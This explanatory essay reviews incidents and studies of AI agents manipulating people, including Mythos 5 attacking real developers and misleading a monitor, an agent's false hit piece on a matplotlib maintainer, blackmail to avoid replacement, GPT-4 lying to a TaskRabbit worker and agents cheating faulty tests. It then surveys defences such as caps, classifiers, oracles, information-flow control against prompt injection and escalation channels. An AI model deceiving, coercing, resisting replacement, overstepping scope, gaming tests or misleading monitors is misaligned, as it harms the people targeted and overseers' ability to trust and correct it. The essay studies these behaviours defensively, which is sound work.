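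AISI also gave some agents on the harder of the two networks the prompt for the easier one, which led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI's agents had likewise turned to their message board mostly when their tasks were impossible. But seemingly impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation, since some of AISI's agents went beyond the test even with the right prompt.

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a broader objection: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Human hackers routinely deceive staff to get into a network, so an agent told to hack might do the same without any general tendency to manipulate people. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, replies that agents from several developers keep choosing methods nobody authorised, even though the developers have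 billions of dollars at stake in preventing it.

Mitchell's objection is a good reason not to apply the 21% figure to an agent that looks after billing code, but it is a weaker defence of what the agent did. A security company would expect a human tester to know, without being told, not to send malware to a stranger.

### Did the agent think the people were real?

AISI says it can't be certain. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent reasoned at one point that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet it seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. If it believed they were, the incident is better evidence of poor judgement than of willingness to deceive people.

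*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, tested this explanation. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change, removed wording that described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue from the edited summary with simulated tools, so that it couldn't harm anyone.

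With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would hurt a real person. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The order evidently worked much better than the facts that justified it, so a company that wants its agent to leave certain people alone should tell it to, rather than rely on it to infer this. Three out of 25 is still too many, though, and with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

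Because of the gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did, an evaluator who only asked it whether deceiving a maintainer was acceptable would have got the right answer but learned little about its behaviour. Five of the other models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested had a similar gap, though for three of them it largely disappeared when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

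Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. It cited a file in the project with instructions for Claude, but many human programmers keep one. It also argued that a proper exercise would never require attacking a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a stranger. This assumes that the exercise required the attack. A model that was merely confused would presumably also make bad arguments that the maintainer was real, but the researchers found no clearly invalid ones. They call the pattern motivated reasoning, and suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task.

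Anthropic (2026) found something similar when it investigated a different incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public software library. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when they were shown the same evidence one piece at a time and without the task. Mythos 5 could apparently interpret the evidence correctly when its answer did not affect a task. Its reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which accepted that the environment was simulated and therefore classified the actions as harmless. A human approver who relies on an agent's explanation could make the same mistake.

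A company's agent has much less reason to think that its colleagues are simulated, so this excuse should come up less often at work. It still comes up, though. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, a model showed signs of thinking it was in a simulation.

### How often do other models do it?

To find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual, AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each one gave the agent a permitted target and a history of failed attempts to break into it. AISI counted how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as an open-source maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues also sorted the reasons the models gave for not doing this.

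| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
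| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros should be interpreted differently. The main reason GPT-5.5 didn't attack was that it expected to fail, so a more capable model that decided on the same basis might attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer model attacked more often than its predecessors.

These figures aren't rates of manipulation either, because an agent can sometimes deliver malicious code without persuading anyone to accept it. AISI counted attempts to influence a human reviewer as a separate stage. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs but tried to influence a reviewer in only 6%. Many of its runs ended early because it had used up its memory, so the 6% figure might otherwise have been higher.

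Several of the models may also have known they were being tested. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were made up, and it may have been more reckless than usual because it thought nothing was real. The newer Claude models may instead have behaved better than usual, because they often suspected that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the fall from 60% to almost nothing reflects a real improvement.

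Anthropic's own tests are a reason for caution about that fall. In a simulated task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. Those two newer models attacked in 1% or fewer of AISI's runs. The two tests counted different things, but the gap is so large that no single number can describe how willing a model is to break the rules.

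General tests can also miss the problem. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but in AISI's simulations Mythos 5 attacked outsiders more than seven times as often.

### The matplotlib agent

In February 2026, an agent with a much more ordinary job, called MJ Rathbun, turned against Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The library has about 130 million downloads a month, according to a post by Shambaugh that Longterm Wiki reproduces. MJ Rathbun had submitted a pull request that would make the library slightly faster, and Shambaugh had closed it.

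Willison (2026) reports that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the post accused him of "gatekeeping" and said he had closed the request because he had decided that AI agents weren't welcome. The complaint had some basis, since Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions and Shambaugh had set this task aside to help beginners learn. But the agent had also researched him personally and added false claims.

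The agent's attack on Shambaugh's reputation punished him for refusing, so it was closer to coercion than persuasion. The attack didn't get the code merged, and the maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

The post persuaded some bystanders. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mainly where people had linked directly to its post. His estimate is informal, but it shows how a blocked agent might win support from others against the person who refused it. Ars Technica later had to withdraw an article about the affair because it contained AI-generated quotations that Shambaugh had never written.

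The agent's operator came forward anonymously several days later, in an account that appears in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which reproduces another of Shambaugh's posts. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and said the agent ran with very little supervision. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually told it to reply without asking. After the attack drew complaints, the operator told the agent only to "act more professional" and left it running for six days.

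The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. Taken literally, one sentence of the statement means that the operator told the agent what to say, but the operator seems to have left out the word "not".

If the account is true, nobody told the agent to attack people or gave it much reason not to, but the operator's instructions still explain a good deal of its behavior. The agent was supposed to blog often about its work and how people responded to it, so a post about a rejection was almost routine. The post's tone may have come from a file describing the agent's personality, which included lines calling it a programming "God" and instructing it not to "stand down" when it was right. The agent could edit this file, and the operator claimed not to know when some of those lines had appeared.

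Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a person pretending to be one. The evidence that the agent acted on its own is that it worked for 59 hours without a long break, produced long posts faster than a person could have researched them, and later apologised, which a troll would be less likely to do. However, the operator is anonymous, had an obvious motive to play down their role, and released no logs. They had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company has a full record.

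These odds seem reasonable, although they are the judgement of one person, who was the target. Shambaugh argues that the answer hardly matters to the victims, because easy, untraceable harassment is bad whoever starts it. That is true, but the answer matters a great deal for judging whether agents tend to do this on their own, because if the operator ordered the post, the case is just another example of an agent following instructions.

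### Blackmail by email

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known experiments on whether a threatened agent will use what it knows against people. Each of 16 models from several developers ran as an email agent at an invented company. The agent learned from the company's messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the agent that afternoon. Nobody told the agent to protect itself or use the information.

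In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The agents in these runs had a stated goal that conflicted with the company's new direction, but some models resorted to blackmail even without that conflict, when they faced only the threat of replacement. Instructions not to use employees' private affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

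Critics called the scenario contrived, and Anthropic largely agreed. It had put the secret and the threat side by side in a short set of emails and had closed off gentler ways for the agent to achieve its goal. The setup also resembled the plot of a thriller, and the models had been trained on many thrillers, so they could have predicted what was supposed to happen next. The 96% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often agents blackmail executives outside experiments, where Anthropic knew of no such case at the time.

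However, the artificial set-up may not have raised the rate. When Opus 4 was asked to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, but a model that was only playing along with a story would probably have blackmailed more often when it thought the situation wasn't real.

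Anthropic has reported that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has never resorted to blackmail in this test. Part of this improvement over earlier models is probably real, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused nearly every instruction to coerce a reviewer in the experiments by Smith and colleagues. But the scenario is now famous, and a model trained on text about it may recognise it. Even without that problem, zero cases in 100 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The result also covers only Anthropic's models. Other researchers have tested whether giving an agent somewhere to report its concerns makes blackmail less likely.

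### The hired CAPTCHA solver

The oldest of these cases is from 2023, when the group now called METR tested GPT-4 before its release. GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve it. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it shouldn't reveal that it was and claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker then solved the puzzle.

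Retellings often leave out how much help GPT-4 had. A researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model, which could only produce text. But GPT-4 seems to have come up with the lie without a researcher suggesting it. In a sense, GPT-4 was a message-only agent, with a researcher carrying out whatever it proposed.

CAPTCHAs still stop some agents. In one of AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 gave up on attacking an open-source project partly because it couldn't get past the CAPTCHA required to open a GitHub account.

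### The cases side by side

| Case | What the agent couldn't do | Whom it approached | Did it work? | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| myNetwork, 2026 | Merge its code | Two developers, a student, other AI agents | No | The student's test of the code and the maintainer's refusal |
| matplotlib, 2026 | Get its code accepted | The maintainer and the public | No, but some readers took its side | The maintainers kept the request closed |
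| Blackmail experiments, 2025 | Prevent its replacement | An invented executive | Unknown, as there was nobody to give in | The experiment ended |
| CAPTCHA, 2023 | Solve a visual puzzle | A hired worker | Yes | Nothing |

The agent succeeded only when it asked for something small from a person who had no reason to care about the result. This fits the evidence that people comply most readily with minor requests. Both maintainers had already become suspicious or said no, and they were protecting something they had worked on for years. A busy engineer looking at somebody else's code might behave more like the TaskRabbit worker.

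However, the table probably understates how effective manipulation is. The two failures in 2026 became public because somebody noticed what the agent was doing. If an agent had used a plausible lie to persuade a maintainer to accept a change, there might be no incident to report.

AISI caught the agent because of unusual network traffic, which an agent that can only send messages wouldn't produce. If the agent had only emailed the maintainer, somebody would have had to read the emails and recognise them as dishonest to catch it.

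### What a clean test would need

None of these agents was a message-only agent choosing freely how to respond to a block. The agent that attacked myNetwork could run code, open accounts and send files, and its task was to break into something. Nobody knows how far a person directed the matplotlib agent, and a researcher made suggestions to GPT-4. The agents in the blackmail experiments come closest because they acted mainly by email, but Anthropic had left them few ways to reach their goals other than blackmail.

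According to The Record, AISI noted that neither Anthropic's recent incidents nor OpenAI's involved deceiving people. The agents used technical attacks instead. That might mean that agents seldom choose manipulation, or only that these agents had easier options. An agent barred from executing actions would lose those options, and it could then try to manipulate people or simply report that it was stuck. We can't tell which from these incidents, because the agents never faced that choice.

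A clean test would give the agent an ordinary task, such as fixing the billing code, but let it only read files and send messages. A colleague would then refuse the agent something it needed to finish the task. The agent would need an honest alternative, such as explaining the problem to a manager or admitting failure, because we learn little about an agent's preferences when it has no acceptable option. Nobody would tell it to be persuasive or never to give up.

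The researchers would also need a comparison group in which the colleague agreed straight away. Agents make false claims even when nothing blocks them, so the researchers would need to measure how many more they make after a refusal. Honest requests, misleading claims and threats would have to be counted separately, since a second polite email isn't manipulation. The researchers would also have to score attempts as well as successes, because otherwise the same agent would look worse with a gullible colleague than with a sceptical one.

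The hardest requirement to meet is realism. Simulated colleagues are safe, but models increasingly recognise simulations. Real colleagues would have to agree to take part without knowing when the test would happen, as employees do in phishing exercises. A company could also search its records for cases in which somebody refused an agent's request. It would not have to stage anything, but it would have no control over what the agent had asked for.

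Such a test would have to be large. If an agent tried to manipulate somebody after one refusal in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. If it made misleading claims in 1% of ordinary runs and 2% of blocked ones, they would need about 2,300 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AISI wasn't looking for such effects, and its 122 runs were far too few to detect them reliably. Yet these rates could matter in practice. At one attempt per 1,000 refusals, an agent that met 20 refusals every working day would try to manipulate a colleague about five times a year.

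## Can the channel be limited without losing its value?

If the company in the running example silenced its agent, nobody would hear about the double charging. The company would prefer to block only the harmful messages, but software can't reliably tell them from the useful ones, since an honest mistake looks much like good advice. Most practical limits therefore control whom the agent can write to, how often, in what form, and what readers do before they act.

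### Recipient lists and caps

If an agent has a fixed list of recipients, the software refuses to send its messages to any other address, whatever the model writes. In the compliance model, this lowers the number of people who might agree to a harmful request. If each recipient agrees 1% of the time, an agent with four recipients has about a 4% chance of finding one who does, compared with 87% for an agent with 200.

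The company also has to choose whom the agent can message. It could list two billing engineers, their manager and someone in finance, and leave out the deployment agent. But the list controls only who receives a message first, so the company gains little if an engineer's own AI assistant passes the messages on to the deployment agent. The list can also keep a warning from the person who needs it. If the fault turns out to be in the tax code, whose owner isn't on the list, the owner will get the warning only if somebody forwards it.

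A cap limits how many messages an agent sends or how many times it tries something. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends caps on tool calls, retries and spending, mainly to stop runaway loops, but offers no test results. Against persuasion, a cap on repeated requests would probably help more than a cap on the total. In the reviews that Smith and colleagues staged, a refusal didn't end the agent's attempt. If an approver accepts a bad proposal 8% of the time and judges each attempt afresh, the agent has a 57% chance of getting approval within ten attempts, but only 15% within two. Honest changes often need several rounds of review too, so the company might count only resubmissions with unchanged code toward the cap.

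Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar limit of three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total. If Claude Code reaches either limit and nobody is there to ask, the software ends the run.

A cap on length might also help, since the AI in the debating experiments lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. An agent limited to fifty words could rarely explain a billing fault, but it could still name the test that demonstrates it.

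### Drafts that a person sends

If the agent can only write drafts, a person reads every message before the recipient does. The Isle of Man's centre wants this review for all external emails. Doctors have tried it on a fairly large scale at several hospitals, which now use AI to draft replies to patients.

In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the AI's draft 58% of the time and kept more than a tenth of its text in 43% of those cases, or about a quarter of all messages. So these clinicians weren't just clicking "send", but a draft that people mostly rewrite doesn't save them much time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found low uptake in hospital pilots and inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

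Checking can remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinics, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

A doctor who checks a note was in the room when the patient spoke, but a support worker who sends the agent's apology to overcharged customers has no such first-hand knowledge. They would fix a rude sentence, but they probably wouldn't notice that the agent had left out every customer who pays by invoice. Somebody who knows the billing system should therefore check the draft, and the main drawback is the time this takes them.

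### Narrow answers and safe oracles

Free text gives an agent the most room to persuade. The company could replace it with a form with fields for the file, the line, a test that reproduces the fault, and a severity chosen from three options. In the cheap-talk example, an ideal engineer could trust at most three levels of severity, so the three options would lose no severity information that such an engineer could have used. But the form leaves out the explanation, which often saves the engineer an hour.

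*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) develops the idea of limiting an AI to narrow answers much further. It proposes two designs for an Oracle AI that might be safe to question even if the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and has at least one possible answer that would eventually lead people to release it.

The low-bandwidth Oracle can only choose from a list of answers that its designers already consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". Its reward must depend on the current answer alone, because an Oracle that optimized for later rewards might give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together.

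Two Oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to five bits, which is a choice among 32 options, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. If they ask two Oracles for five bits each, they read a ten-bit message that nobody has judged safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose verifying the first half before asking for the second. This would suit the running example, because "Which of these 32 files contains the fault?" is a five-bit question, and an engineer can check the file before asking which function contains it.

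A short answer can still make itself true. If an Oracle names the share that will rise most, investors may buy it and push up the price. The second design, the counterfactual Oracle, removes the incentive to do this by rewarding the Oracle only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, a random "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automated system waits for the true outcome and scores the prediction. The rest of the time, the software shuts the Oracle down with no reward, and only then do people read what it wrote. If F is the outcome and o the Oracle's answer, the reward is

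R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule, such as one based on −(F − o)², that is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. The Oracle's best answer is therefore the value of F it would expect if nobody saw the prediction. It gains nothing by manipulating a reader, because its reward is zero whenever there is one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on invented companies whose profits depend partly on the forecast. Once a forecast is public, the profit becomes 60% of the forecast plus 70% of what the profit would otherwise have been. A company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 after a forecast of 6. An ordinary Oracle rewarded for accuracy would do best to forecast 10.5, because that forecast would produce a profit of exactly 10.5 (0.6 × 10.5 + 0.7 × 6). The counterfactual Oracle, a small neural network, learned to predict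 the profit a company would make if no forecast were published.

A warning should predict what will happen if nobody reads it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. The company could ask, "How many customers will we overcharge next month if nobody reads this?" and then fix the code, and the agent would lose nothing for having been wrong. But some warnings would have to go unread, and in those months customers would pay twice. The 2021 paper proposes a variant that erases warnings only in the world model the AI uses for planning, so no real warning would have to go unread.

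The counterfactual design also works only for questions with measurable outcomes, which excludes much of what an engineer would want to ask, such as whether a fix will be easy to maintain. More seriously, it depends on the AI pursuing exactly the reward its designers wrote down, and nobody can guarantee that a trained language model will do this.

A list of permitted answers depends less on the AI's aims, since it also restricts a hostile AI. But it doesn't make the answers true. If an engineer asks whether a change is safe to deploy, a wrong "yes" can cause harm even though it conveys only one bit.

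### Telling people what is writing to them

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Such labels are easy to add, but they seem to do little to make an AI less persuasive.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for one side. Attitudes moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position without an AI label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. In every group, 98–99% of participants knew they had been talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found the same with written messages and 1,601 Americans. However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, includes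 some earlier studies in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label credited them to an AI.

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment also saw the chatbot's purpose and its instructions, including the one to hide its goal. Their attitudes moved only 6.3 points, and they argued back more. The company could do something similar by putting a line under each proposal: "This agent's training rewarded it when people accepted its changes." In the cheap-talk model, that amounts to telling the engineer the agent's bias, b.

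However, the disclosure didn't depend on whether the chatbot was right, so a line that halves the influence of bad proposals may also halve that of a correct warning about double charging. Readers may also get used to the line, and the company can disclose only the aims it knows about. The disclosure probably belongs more on proposals, which an engineer will examine anyway, than on fault reports.

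### Checking against other evidence

An approver does better with evidence that the agent didn't choose, and Anthropic built its automated approver on this idea. The classifier that checks Claude Code's riskier actions sees only the user's messages and the bare commands. The software removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and it removes tool results because a stranger may have planted instructions in them. When the engineers put this text back, the classifier did worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

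Limiting the channel deprives the classifier of some context. If Claude cancels job "abc123", for example, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up the ID or invented it. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of real cases in which Claude had overstepped. There were only 52 such cases, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly determined that the user had agreed to it.

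An engineer can apply the same principle by reading the code change and the payment provider's records before reading the agent's account of them. This might take ten minutes instead of one, which is reasonable for billing code but excessive for a spelling correction.

The company also has to protect the evidence from the agent. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so any agent that passed must have cheated. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing but made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Read-only access to the tests preserved performance on ordinary tasks but prevented only some of the cheating.

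### What an approval is worth

Anthropic's published approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts has risen from 93% to 97%. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Habitual acceptance therefore weakens the safeguard because people stop reading the prompts and then remove a step that seems pointless.

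Suppose that one in 200 of an agent's proposals is harmful, and that an approver accepts 97% of the harmless ones and, like Anthropic's testers, 86% of the harmful ones. Among the accepted proposals, about one in 225 is still harmful. The approval step has cost the approver's time on every proposal and hardly changed the risk. With the classifier's figures, which are 11% of harmful commands accepted and 0.4% of harmless actions blocked, the risk would fall to about one in 1,800. (Those two percentages come from different tests, so this is only a rough comparison.)

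A second approver should help, and we can calculate how much for one case in Anthropic's study, because the testers and the classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 937. The testers blocked 143, but the classifier had missed only six of those. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If their errors had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, rather than six. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently also harder for people to catch.

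A company with careless human approvers would thus gain a lot from adding the classifier, but a company that already has the classifier would gain almost nothing from adding careless approvers. For the billing fix, an engineer who tests the code and a finance employee who looks at last month's refunds would be a better pair than two engineers who read the same explanation from the agent. The engineer and the finance employee have different information, so they are less likely to make the same mistake. Using two approvers takes more staff time, though, and customers keep paying twice until both have answered.

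### When the agent reads messages from strangers

The limits described so far protect people from the agent. If the agent reads customers' emails, the company also has to worry about how those emails could affect the agent.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective prompt injections now resemble social engineering. Early ones were blunt commands on a web page, while later ones look like ordinary office email with a plausible reason for each step. One such email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, worked half the time in testing. Filters that classify incoming text as safe or malicious usually miss these messages, because recognising one is about as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

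OpenAI compares an agent to a customer support worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker or threaten them. The employer trains its staff but still expects a few of these attempts to work, so a separate system limits how much any customer can get back. OpenAI similarly wants designers to assume that someone will sometimes deceive the agent, and to limit what a deceived agent can do.

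An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and something harmful for the agent to do. ChatGPT's defence, Safe Url, targets the second. It is designed to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI doesn't say how often this works. Confirmation also depends on the user reading the request. OpenAI says these attempted transfers are rare, which should make users less likely to approve them automatically.

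The billing agent can't pay refunds, but finance may pay them based only on its messages. Following OpenAI's reasoning, the company could let finance refund up to $50 per customer this way and require the payment records for anything above that. A customer who deceived the agent would then gain at most $50.

A stricter approach, information-flow control, tracks where each piece of data came from and uses this to decide what the agent may do next. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. When a tool returns an email from a stranger, FIDES labels the text as untrusted, stores it, and gives the main model only a name for it, such as "email 1". The main model can pass "email 1" to another tool without reading the email. If it needs information from the email, a second model with no tools reads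 it and replies, and that reply can be limited to yes or no or a choice from a list. Before any consequential action, a fixed rule checks whether untrusted text could have influenced the choice, and blocks the action if so.

Costa and colleagues tested the system in four simulated settings with GPT-4o as the model:

| Design | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
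|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with the blocking rule | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with the blocking rule | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

(The completion rates are from runs without attacks. The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.)

The rule alone stopped every attack, and hiding the untrusted text let the agent do some of the work that the rule had prevented. FIDES still completed only about half of the banking tasks, while the ordinary agent completed nearly all of them. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a task such as "pay the bill in this file" requires the agent to do what a document says. The rest should shrink as models improve. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's more capable o1 model, instead of 41%.

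In the running example, a second model could read each complaint and report only whether the customer describes a double charge and on which invoice. The agent that writes to the engineers would never see the customer's wording. The company could also label every message from the message-only agent as untrusted when the deployment agent receives it, so that none could trigger a deployment. This would prevent the message-only agent from using the deployment agent's permissions, but the deployment agent could no longer deploy the fixes it requests, and a person would have to step in again.

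Costa and colleagues' guarantee covers an agent's actions but not the truth of its text. A misleading email can still lead the agent to write a misleading summary, which a person may then believe. Since a message-only agent mostly produces text for people, information-flow control protects the agents around it better than it protects its human colleagues.

### The case for letting the agent speak

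Every limit described here also makes it harder for an agent to report a fault, ask for help or object to an instruction. OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face attack listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among its causes, according to Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*

An escalation channel is such an exit, a tool that lets the agent report a problem to somebody with authority instead of carrying on. Gomez first tried one in the simulated blackmail scenario, where it cut the rate of harmful actions across ten models from 38.73% to 1.21%. However, the scenario had closed off most gentler options, so the result may mainly show that models take a decent option when somebody adds one.

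Gomez's 2026 experiment used more ordinary work. Eight models attempted nine programming problems with faulty tests, which rejected some correct solutions or contained wrong data. Gomez varied whether a model had an escalation channel and a written policy against cheating, and counted how often it cheated. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) repeated the comparison with agents that had to set up software requiring a package they couldn't obtain. Matter also tested a version of the policy with a rule against the specific form of cheating that the task encouraged.

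| Runs in which the agent cheated | Neither | Channel only | Policy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomez, eight models | 23.6% | 15.0% | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| Matter, Qwen3.5-Plus, policy with exact rule | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Matter, GPT-5.6 Luna, policy with exact rule | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

In both studies, combining the policy with the channel worked best. In Matter's, the channel alone didn't help because neither model ever used it, and without the exact rule, Qwen cheated in all 16 runs even with both the policy and the channel. Gomez's models solved 52.5% of problems with both and 50.6% with neither, so they weren't using the channel to avoid work. Two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining cheating. Her instructions also told the models that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, which may have mattered as much as the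 channel itself.

Agents also need to be able to stop. When Matter gave agents strict instructions and a channel, and ended the run as soon as they filed a report, neither model cheated in any of 16 runs. Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for a human and quit, which cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The report's format also made a difference. When Matter transferred the measures to existing systems, the measures failed in one of them until the report became a proper tool and a new prompt put less stress on passing the tests.

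Of the 154 reports that Gomez's models filed, 153 named the real defect. In the runs with a channel, monitoring the models' visible reasoning and code comments revealed the defect 38.2% of the time, and adding the reports raised this to 48.3%. However, every problem in those runs had a defect, so the experiment couldn't show how often agents would file reports about problems without one. Matter's evidence is encouraging but limited, since no agent filed a report about the one repository that worked. When there are several agents, they could also misuse reports against each other. Gomez cites an experiment in which misaligned agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors, and wants designers to verify both the sender and the content.

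Too many reports would be a problem even if all of them were honest. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) describes the trade-off between letting an agent's errors spread because it never asks a human and saving no work because it always asks. The agent should ask when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm the error would do, exceeds the value of the human's time. If a check takes an engineer ten minutes and a bad billing change creates 100 hours of work, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above about 1 in 600. Few people could estimate their own reliability that finely, and the paper found that models are badly calibrated too, with calibration varying widely even within one model family. The company should therefore decide in advance that a human must approve every billing change, and let the agent use its judgement on smaller matters.

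The channel in Gomez's study was very narrow, allowing only a structured report to a single authority. An agent therefore doesn't need unrestricted messaging to object or report a fault. The company could tightly restrict the billing agent's ordinary messages and still give it a short form that goes to a named engineer, doesn't count towards any cap, and lets the agent stop work after filing it.
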